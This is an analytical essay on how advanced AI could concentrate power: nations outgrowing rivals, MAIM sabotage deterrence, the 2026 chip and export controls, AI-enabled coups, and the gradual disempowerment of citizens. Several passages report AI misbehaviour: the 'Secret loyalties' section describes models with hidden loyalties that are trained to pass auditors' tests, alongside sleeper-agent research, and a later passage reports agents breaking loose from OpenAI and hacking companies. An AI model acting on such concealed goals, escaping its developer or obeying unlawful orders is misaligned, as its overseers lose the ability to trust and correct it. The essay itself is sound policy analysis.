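| Leader's starting share | Doublings needed to match the rest | Longest doubling time that works |
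|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 16 weeks |
| 5% | 4.2 | 6 weeks |
| 1% | 6.6 | 4 weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar initially estimated a doubling time of about a year, and Davidson says it is hard to know whether it would fall below three months soon after a software explosion. To outgrow all the others, a country the size of the United States would need a doubling time of around three months, while a really small one would need machines that double about every month. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agrees that it is above 5%. The case that a small country could outgrow the others seems to rest mostly on that possibility.

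### Sunlight and permanence

An economic lead on Earth might not last, because the leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. Davidson's second argument is that before the others caught up, the leader might take resources that nobody owns yet, especially the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth.

Suppose a country temporarily produces 90% of world output and takes a proportionate 90% of the solar system's energy. Its share hasn't grown, but the country no longer needs better technology to keep it, because other countries that copy its solar panels still can't collect the sunlight its panels already catch.

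Whether a country could take more than its proportional share is less clear. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that being first would matter enormously, because mines in space could make the solar collectors that power more mines. In its model, a project's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, so someone who noticed a $500 million project that late would have to spend $40 billion to match it. The essay gives a subjective estimate of 20 to 60 years for building a full swarm of collectors around the sun. Davidson commented that growth on Earth alone might decide the outcome before anyone got that far.

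Other countries could also see this coming. If they expected the leader to take everything, they would have a strong reason to stop it while they still could.

### Why rivals might not wait

Davidson deliberately set aside the possibility that other countries would attack. That possibility is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain control over its future, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

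The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a country attacks first to stop a project it considers a threat to its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They also think sabotage is feasible, because AI datacenters are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

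MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a proposal. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the threat more predictable by discussing which activities would provoke sabotage, starting with mild measures, and eventually inspecting one another's datacenters. They mainly want to deter AI research that runs without people.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

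1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks the American projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI down as its proponents expect. The same figures give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious attacks and the United States does not back down. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who finds them reasonable should take the risk of MAIM failing violently nearly as seriously as the chance of it working.

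The critics' strongest point is about incentives. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or refuses and is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows it down, and that a country that goes ahead anyway reveals its intentions. This reply is fair if the protection is both costly and visible. David Abecassis objects that fully automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Jason Ross Arnold points out that governments may not be able to tell how far a rival has progressed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that danger but say it comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

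Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes. A country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to tighten its security anyway to stop others from copying its technology. Its rivals would then lose both their best chance of catching up and their mildest way of slowing it down. They could easily take the new security as a sign that they had to act soon.

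### The export controls of late 2026

The US and Chinese governments both took new steps in autumn 2026 to slow the spread of AI technology, though neither has said that it wants to outgrow the rest of the world.

The American rule took effect on 19 November and covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing. Earlier controls had limited sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese developer could still rent them abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a datacenter anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s,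 well under 1% of the computing power at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Datacenters already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that a Commerce Department rule will help protect "America's lead in the AI race". But the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), also says the United States wants to promote worldwide adoption of American technology. The rule formally repeals most of a 2025 framework that would have limited chip sales around the world and controlled the export of some model weights.

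China's draft controls, published on 16 October, cover the technology itself. Of the 40 technologies they list, 23 are AI technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26. Developers could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Exporting models with at least 2 trillion parameters could require permission. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that threshold, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

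The exceptions are large. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and developers would get simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse is one of its aims.

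These efforts are modest by Davidson's standard. The American rule may slow Chinese developers considerably, because it limits how much computing they can do. But both countries still let foreigners use their models and study the answers, because their companies want customers. The two governments have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. This cooperation suggests that neither is making an all-out attempt to leave the other behind, though that could change quickly if one began to pull ahead.

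### Voters in the leading country

A government that seriously tried to outgrow the rest of the world would need far more control over its economy. It would have to decide which companies could sell what to whom, keep foreigners away from new machines, and probably stop researchers from publishing. Officials would have good security reasons to do much of this in secret, so voters would know little about a policy that made them poorer in the short run.

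Democracy makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, and could also be harmed if one did. Companies would lobby against losing foreign customers, and Davidson expects many Americans to dislike shutting other democracies out of trade. He thinks a small group that had seized power could restrict trade much more easily, because it could have obedient AI run the government and block the sales. A freely elected government is most likely to try to outgrow authoritarian rivals together with its allies, since voters might support that.

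Even if elections in the leading country went on as before, most of the people affected couldn't vote in them. Americans, for example, are about 4% of the world's population, so a singleton under a well-functioning American democracy would leave the other 96% subject to decisions by a government they could neither choose nor remove.

### Allies without frontier AI

Countries such as Germany, Japan and Australia could be on the winning side and still lose much of their independence. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in 2025 the United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing and the European Union had less than 5%. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly reported large AI chip sites in operation.

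An army that relies on foreign AI may lose access to it in a crisis. Falling tax revenue is a slower problem. If AI shifts income from workers to companies abroad, a parliament may have less and less to spend. Its members would still be elected, but they might have little power over the things that matter most to their voters.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build AI infrastructure together. A government with datacenters on its territory can tax and inspect them and demand local partners. They compare this to the power of oil exporters, and suggest that even a single-digit share of the world's computing could give a country leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. The comparison slightly overstates a host country's power, because oil producers own their oil, while a host country may have only a building full of American chips, running American models that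 need constant updates from their developer. A government could shut the building down, but it would probably lose its own access to AI too.

The new American chip rule shows how unequal such relationships can be. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users headquartered in the United States. A qualifying American company in São Paulo can therefore get chips more easily than a Brazilian competitor.

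Building datacenters quickly can also weaken local democracy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI datacenter takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Much of the German delay comes from a crowded electricity grid, which better policy could fix without taking political power from anyone. But some delays elsewhere exist because residents have a right to object, and a government that removed those delays would give up some local democracy to protect national democracy.

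America's allies have the most bargaining power early on. Today, the American-led bloc produces half of world output only if nearly all its members are counted, and it needs Dutch and Japanese equipment to make chips. If the United States alone came to produce 70% of world output and learned to replace that equipment, it would no longer need its allies for either purpose and could leave them behind. The allies would need to secure any guarantees they wanted before then.

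### If the leader is an autocracy

An autocracy would have some advantages in trying to outgrow the rest of the world. Its ruler could forbid profitable sales and override local opposition without worrying about the next election. China also generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, which would help if progress came to depend on factories and power stations. China's main weakness is chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and they expect the figure to be 1–2% in 2026.

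They also argue that growth has usually created a problem for autocrats, because a modern economy needs skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and a strong army can become a rival centre of power. AI could let a ruler gain wealth and weapons while depending less on workers and soldiers. China and many other authoritarian states already spend as much on domestic security as on external defence, and AI would make surveillance cheaper.

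Foreign countries limit autocrats too. They can impose sanctions, take in exiles, publish what a regime censors, and show its people that others live differently. An autocracy that had outgrown the rest of the world could ignore the sanctions and press other governments to hand over the exiles. Democracies might keep their elections, but their voters could hardly elect a government that the autocracy was determined to keep out of power.

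## Seizing power with an AI workforce

Democracy in the leading country could also end from within, if a president, a general or a company head used AI to take over the state. In the past, anyone who tried this needed many helpers. An AI that could replace those helpers might be much less capable than one that could defeat a foreign power, because a plotter inside the state could use the state's own weapons.

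### How coups succeed or fail

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the outcome of a coup depends mainly on coordination, rather than on which side has more guns or more support within the army. Most soldiers don't want to fight one another or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do and does the same. Plotters therefore try to capture the radio station so they can convince everyone that they have already won. Senior generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they can call other commanders together and tell them the matter is settled.

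Spain's failed coup of February 1981 fits this account. About 200 Civil Guards held the parliament at gunpoint and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia, but most regional commanders waited to see what would happen. Shortly after one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and condemned the coup. Each commander now knew that the others had heard him, and the attempt collapsed the next day.

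Refusal to carry out orders can also stop a leader who already holds office. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the National Assembly building but did not drag the members out, and 190 members voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon, gave some of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems would carry out such orders in full unless someone had designed them not to.

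A plotter might need only a few robots to take over an army. In an invented example, an army has ten brigades and the plotter commands one. Of the other nine commanders, the most willing would join once three brigades were on the plotter's side, the next once there were four, and so on up to the seventh, who would need nine. The last two would never join. With only one brigade, the plotter attracts nobody. But if the government replaces the last two brigades with robots that obey the plotter, the plotter starts with three. The most willing commander then joins, which makes four and brings in the next, until the whole army has changed sides. If the robots refused illegal orders, the plotter would be stuck at one brigade, and no broadcast could frighten the robots into joining.

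### Loyalty to one leader

The most detailed study of how AI might change coups is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. The paper identifies three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help someone seize power.

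If AI is openly loyal to one leader, that leader no longer has to win people over. Forethought does not expect such loyalty by default, because lawyers, engineers and the public will press for AI that follows the law, especially in the military. But even leaders who are not planning a coup have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and they already have the authority to ask for them.

In one of the report's short scenarios, the danger arises without anyone plotting to seize power. An army rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The president, who is commander-in-chief, wants the robots to follow presidential orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody clearly decides which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out some illegal orders, and people may not find out which ones until a president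 gives them.

This is probably the most convincing part of the report, since the problem exists even for honest designers. Courts, legislatures and presidents sometimes disagree about what is legal, and a machine may not know enough to judge. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to human operators. To guard against a coup, a robot would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insists is lawful, and many people would not want to give a weapon that discretion. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* likewise notes that human soldiers might mutiny if they received unlawful orders, a check that automation removes.

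A new ruler with such a workforce would also be harder to remove. General strikes have brought down governments, but they would achieve little if AI did the strikers' jobs. The ruler could eventually also replace the people who helped with the coup, which ought to make potential accomplices hesitate.

### Rulers would still need engineers

Some governments are already interested in replacing officials with AI. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both examples come from *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), which summarises an article Gunitsky wrote with Bruce Schneier.

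Autocrats have a special reason to want an AI workforce. A capable general or minister is useful but could threaten their power, so autocrats tend to appoint loyal but less competent people and govern badly as a result. They could use AI to monitor subordinates more closely or replace them, and either would reduce the need to choose between loyalty and competence.

Gunitsky doubts that it would work. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. They could delay a warning, hide a threat or change whom the software flags for arrest without the ruler noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who were supposed to protect emperors and ended up selling the throne. The Russian government seems to understand the danger of losing such people. When IT specialists began leaving in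 2022, it exempted them from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

Many autocrats would also depend on foreigners. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the giant datacenter in Abu Dhabi, so the computers behind the Emirates' plans will be subject to American law. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly the US government can withdraw access. However, rulers have employed foreign guards for centuries because foreigners have few local allies.

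Officials can also resist before anyone replaces them. China's "Zero Trust" system compared records from over 150 government databases to detect corruption, and it flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. The officials it monitored pushed back, apparently because it worked too well, and local governments began to abandon it in 2019.

These are good reasons to doubt that an autocrat could automate the state soon, but they are less reassuring about the longer run because they assume that AI will still need expert human staff. Gunitsky says this holds "at least for the foreseeable future", but mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks full autonomy is close. Even if AI still needs engineers, a few dozen of them are a much weaker check than an army, because a ruler has far fewer people to persuade and can pay them extremely well and keep them under guard.

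### Secret loyalties

The engineers, or more likely their boss, could also take power. A system that passes every test of lawful behaviour might still have been trained to help its developer seize power. Forethought thinks that executives of leading AI companies are best placed to plant such a loyalty, though officials, senior employees or foreign spies might also do it.

Building a hidden loyalty into an AI system would be very difficult at present, because it takes a lot of technical work and colleagues might notice. The danger grows when AI does the research. In the report's main scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's human researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive. These systems then build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which does the same to its successor. Years later, the army buys robots that run on a descendant of these models. Its inspectors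 examine the robots carefully, but the company's AI systems have put great effort into making sure the robots pass exactly these tests.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", experimental models that conceal an aim until a particular signal appears. As of April 2025, such deception was basic and easy to detect. Detection methods will improve, but the report warns that auditors might still miss a hidden loyalty if the company has much better AI than they do, or doesn't let them see the training data and the inside of the model. The report does not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one.

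The scenario depends on several doubtful conditions. One developer has to supply most of the army's AI, or at least enough to prevent the rest from intervening. No employee can find out, and the AI's loyalty to the chief executive has to survive every round of retraining. Judging by the figures Chan and colleagues cite, people were still looking closely at most of Anthropic's research in August 2026. And if the AI can deceive every expert auditor about whom it serves, the chief executive can't easily check its loyalty either. The report overlooks this problem by assuming the AI is obedient.

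### Exclusive access and Claude Mythos Preview

A group with much better AI than everyone else could use it for strategy, propaganda, hacking or weapons design, and might be able to seize power even if no army installed it. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow in two ways. First, the cost of training, faster progress by the leading project and perhaps a government takeover of AI development could reduce the number of projects. Second, security rules within each project could keep the most dangerous capabilities from most employees, while a chief executive or head of state could demand unrestricted access. If AI also replaced the researchers who need frontier models for their work, a handful of leaders might be the only people who knew how good the models were.

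The report predicted in April 2025 that companies would probably not release their strongest hacking capabilities to the public, for safety reasons. A year later Anthropic did roughly that. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), Anthropic had found by March 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could hack at the level of a nation state. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers got similar tools.

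The restriction was sensible, but it was also a clear case of exclusive access. For some weeks, only Anthropic's staff had access to the model. Then Anthropic, a private company, decided by its own criteria which banks and software makers deserved early protection. Safety is a good reason to keep a capability from the public, but someone plotting to seize power would give the same reason, so outsiders can't judge the motive from the restriction alone.

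The exclusivity ended in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the general public. By July, Yudkowsky and colleagues write, agents that had broken loose at OpenAI were hacking other companies. These agents were not doing what OpenAI wanted, so they are not an example of obedient AI, and their break-ins don't prove that they matched Mythos. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

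If such capabilities spread within months, a plotter has to act quickly, and the intended victims may be fixing their software in the meantime. But once many groups have the capability, a small one could disrupt a government at a critical moment, even if it couldn't take over. A lead of a few months would also matter far more during a software explosion than it did in 2026.

Theft could shorten the lead further. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, thinks AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while the leader was still building it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the same interview, he estimates a one in three chance that, unless development slows, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He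 mostly worries about whether anyone could control such a system. If somebody could, exclusive access to it would be much more dangerous than exclusive access to Mythos, which could break into computers but had no automated army.

### An elected leader who removes the checks

An elected leader can use AI to seize power without military force. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president decides to deploy AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the president goes ahead, and the courts reluctantly allow it.

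The new workforce could then make each further step easier by looking for weaknesses in the constitution, drafting a legal justification for every measure, writing propaganda, and monitoring opponents and journalists. 80,000 Hours adds that better surveillance and law enforcement could help a leader suppress any challenger. By the time the president asked for military AI that obeyed presidential orders, the people who might have objected could already have lost their jobs or their influence.

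Power shifts gradually in this scenario, so nobody faces a single moment of deciding whether to join a coup. A colonel who would refuse to arrest legislators has no similar chance to refuse a procurement contract. Each measure may also be lawful, or at least legally arguable, and some would improve public services. The president still needs courts to give way, legislators to approve the money and voters not to object too strongly at the next election. AI would make it easier to wear down their resistance, but elected leaders in several countries have done so without it.

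### What each path requires

Forethought describes four ways to use military AI for a coup, and also how AI could help someone carry out an ordinary coup or gradually remove checks on power. These paths differ greatly in how much AI and hardware they require.

| Path | AI and machines required | People who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An elected leader removes checks | Datacenter-bounded AI in government offices | Judges, legislators, voters, soldiers |
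| An ordinary coup with AI planning and propaganda | Datacenter-bounded AI | The soldiers who have to carry it out |
| A leader gives orders to loyal military AI | Robots and drones that can replace soldiers, already in service | Officials and engineers, before deployment |
| A developer uses a secret loyalty | The same machines, and AI good enough to hide the loyalty | Auditors and employees, before deployment |
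| Someone hacks military AI | The same machines, and a very large lead in hacking | Defenders with comparable AI |
| A project secretly builds its own weapons | Nation-scale AI with automated factories | Anyone who notices the factories |

The first two paths need only datacenter-bounded AI, and some of the tools for them already exist. These paths also leave people the most opportunities to refuse.

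For the next three, the state supplies the missing hardware. A company that could not build a tank might gain control of thousands because its software runs them. Datacenter-bounded AI might therefore be enough for a developer to seize a state that had automated its army, but it would be useless for that purpose in a country that still relied on soldiers. Legislatures can influence this without regulating AI research, by deciding how many soldiers to replace and with what.

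A coup would not require a fully automated army. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. According to Singh, plotters might only have to convince those forces that resistance was hopeless. Robots good enough to hold a capital city do not exist yet, but Forethought expects military competition to speed up their deployment.

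Only the last path clearly requires the plotter to have their own industrial base. None of the six requires AI more powerful than any nation, although a successful coup in the country leading in AI might eventually give its new ruler such AI.

### The estimates of November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, is the most recent attempt to quantify these dangers. It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

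Routes involving a head of government account for more than half of the risk of a power seizure. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes involving company leaders have a combined probability of only about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The explanation for this figure is that a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The figure therefore presumably excludes the partnership between a company and a head of government.

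The estimates have wide ranges. Nonplus combined gut judgements about the overall risks with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut judgements. Such a model can stop its author from overlooking a necessary step, but it can't make the inputs more accurate, and small changes in them compound. If a route had five necessary steps, each with a 70% chance, its overall chance would be 17%. At 80% per step, it would be 33%.

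The 23% estimate is therefore not clearly different from, say, 12% or 40%. It is also conditional, so someone who thought superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment then had a 50% chance of being solved, would put the overall chance at about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). The estimate also concerns a far more extreme outcome than the end of democracy in one country. It excludes a junta of 200 people and a dictator whose power stopped at the border, so the chance that AI helps to destroy at least one democracy could easily be higher.

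The ranking is more useful than the numbers because readers can check the reasons for it. A president already commands the army, can demand access to AI on grounds of national security, and can present each step as official business. A chief executive has none of these advantages and can lose a product because of a single letter, as Anthropic did in June. If this is right, there is reason to worry about presidents at least as much as about companies, whatever the exact probabilities. But the ranking depends on governments being able to see what companies are doing. If a software explosion were fast and well hidden, the 8% would probably be too low.

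### Fear of someone else's coup

Warnings about coups could encourage a leader to attempt one. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the 2025 report, suggests that a cynical leader would respond by putting allies in charge of the AI companies and acting against people the leader disliked. The leader might also race faster against China. The leader could present all of this as coup prevention, much as Yoon said that martial law would protect South Korea's constitutional order from "anti-state forces".

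One reply in the same discussion is that attempting a power grab is a bad bet for nearly everyone who fears one. Only one person or a very small group can win, and allies may turn on each other, so most people would do better to cooperate to prevent any coup. Forethought argues similarly that even the most powerful leaders would favour strong protections if they didn't know who would end up in power.

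That argument is good for a senator or an AI researcher but weaker for a president or the head of the leading AI company, who has a fairly good idea of who might end up in power. Such a person may sincerely believe that a rival is about to seize power and would use it worse. Like Singh's soldiers, each leader acts on what they expect the other to do, so two leaders who would both prefer to leave the constitution alone could each decide to seize power first. Protections that both sides can inspect would reduce this fear. Secret preparations against a coup could increase it, because a rival could easily mistake them for preparations to carry one out.

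Another commenter, who does not assume that AI will obey, offers a more unusual justification for a coup. If rule by a small group would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and would prevent one, then a human coup might be justified whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. But a plotter whom most people opposed could not rely on people to monitor the AI, and would have to trust it to carry out the coup. If that left the AI as likely to take over as it would have been without the coup, people would have lost their democracy without reducing the risk.

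## Losing popular leverage without a seizure of power

A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes could largely ignore them without a coup or a cancelled election. How realistic this danger is depends on how much of citizens' power comes from voting and how much from being useful to the people in charge.

### Why rulers share power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in a 2006 book that elites accept democracy because they fear revolution. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, summarise the argument as a game between a rich elite and a poor majority. The elite sets taxes, and the poor can either accept them or revolt. When a revolt looks likely to succeed, the elite would rather share some of its wealth than lose all of it. But the threat comes and goes, and the poor know that the elite can withdraw its concessions once the danger has passed.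 Giving everyone the vote solves this problem because the majority then sets taxes even when revolt is unlikely, and the elite can take the vote away only through a coup or with broad consent.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the elite can hand over at most $40 billion a year, the poor can threaten revolt in only one year out of four, and a revolution would be worth $15 billion a year to the poor after the damage it caused. If the elite pays only when threatened, the poor get at most $10 billion a year on average, so they revolt. If a democracy instead taxes the elite $20 billion every year, the poor get more than they would from a revolution, and the elite keeps the rest of its wealth.

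In this model, if AI-run surveillance and policing made revolt hopeless, an elite that ruled alone would have no reason to extend the vote. The model implies less danger for countries where everyone already has the vote, because an elite that wanted to abolish it would still need a coup or broad consent.

Citizens also have leverage in peaceful times. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs engineers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers may have to grant them political rights. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly argues that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. He thinks AI could break the mutual dependence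 between owners and workers and give elites a reason to undo such reforms, though he presents this as an unlikely worst case.

### Governments that live on oil

In some countries, known as rentier states, the government already lives mostly on rent from something valuable, such as an oil field, and few citizens help to produce that income. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that such governments tend to neglect their people because better schools would not earn them more money. People who have little money also find it hard to make demands, and the ruler can use the oil income to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

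These governments differ in how well they provide for their citizens. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Yet child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's figure fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that links the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Omanis got good hospitals as a result, but they still could not vote out their ruler.

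Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, yet it is still a healthy democracy. One explanation is that it already had a stable democracy and an honest, capable civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti supports this. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Another possible explanation, raised by Rose Hadshar in an interview with 80,000 Hours, is that Norway depends less on oil. The Gulf states get around 70% of their revenue from it and Equatorial Guinea about 90%.

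Dependence on resource revenue can't be the whole explanation. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets only about a third of its revenue from mining, hardly more than Norway gets from oil, yet it has a long history of authoritarian rule and conflict. Timor-Leste has relied heavily on oil and gas money since independence and has repeatedly changed governments through elections. Institutions clearly matter, but no large, rich democracy has ever drawn 90% of its revenue from one industry, so nobody knows whether good institutions would be enough to preserve democracy in that case.

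Rich countries are still far from that position. Corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. If other revenue stayed constant, corporate tax receipts would have to grow 3.3-fold to reach Norway's 30% and 23-fold to reach Saudi Arabia's 75%. If other revenue halved because people earned and spent less, they would have to grow about 1.6-fold and 12-fold. Drago and Laine suggest watching for this shift as a sign that governments are starting to depend on AI companies rather than people.

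### From lost jobs to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of the future without any sudden jump in AI capability. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. AI would remove that need, and people's ability to steer these systems would then weaken too.

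The process starts with jobs. A company that insists on human workers, or on human approval of every decision, loses business to competitors that do not. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, so the change comes sooner. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If wages shrink and nothing replaces them, people also lose much of their influence over what the economy produces.

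AI could also leave people with less control over how their own culture develops. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, which has limited the damage, because a movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. AI systems could write, recommend and repeat such ideas without human followers. They might also become many people's friends and main source of news.

The state would need its citizens less as AI companies came to supply its revenue and AI helped its police detect unrest early. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until ordinary people could hardly understand the law without AI. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying against limits. If the state supports the displaced workers, they depend on it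 even though it no longer needs them.

In Drago and Laine's scenario, a large company first stops hiring junior staff, because that is easier than firing people. As AI improves, the company cuts one layer of employees after another until only a few executives are left. Governments and companies then make their money from AI and lose their reason to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

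Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. They expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse, partly because oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

Both accounts assume that AI will eventually do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, and that anyone who holds back from using it will lose out to competitors. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the whole literature on such scenarios for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If AI remains poor at judgement, as some of the research trials of 2026 suggest it might, people will keep some of their leverage.

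The accounts differ over who would gain power. Drago and Laine mostly imagine it going to powerful people who no longer need anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that it could pass to the AI systems themselves, or to an economy that nobody steers, even if each system follows its instructions exactly. Drago and Laine are also more hopeful. They think a well-run democracy could escape the curse, and that developers could build AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human power.

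### Elections that decide little

Hadshar does not expect Americans to lose the right to vote. She imagines that small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but rely increasingly on big technology companies' AI systems, and that these systems favour candidates the companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits. Voters are fairly content because they are getting richer, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

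Voters in this scenario can still punish a government that cuts their benefits, but they have lost influence over nearly everything else. Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth from AI, though she thinks benefits are a less secure basis for political power than work. Workers can go on strike, while people who live on state payments have nothing similar to withhold. Also, nobody can confiscate people's ability to work, although a government can lock them up.

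Zershaaneh Qureshi, the interviewer, objects that unemployed and retired people can vote too, and that governments do look after their interests. Pensioners in many democracies have great political influence long after they stop working, which shows that votes can protect people who produce little. However, most other adults in those societies work and expect to retire one day, so they have a selfish reason to keep pensions generous. If nobody worked, benefits would no longer have workers' support.

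### Why a datacenter would be enough

People can lose leverage even if nobody has a robot army and no AI company is far ahead of its rivals. A worker loses bargaining power when an employer can get the same work done more cheaply by AI, whether one company sells that AI or ten do. Strong competition between AI companies would prevent any one of them from dominating, but it would also lower the cost of replacing people.

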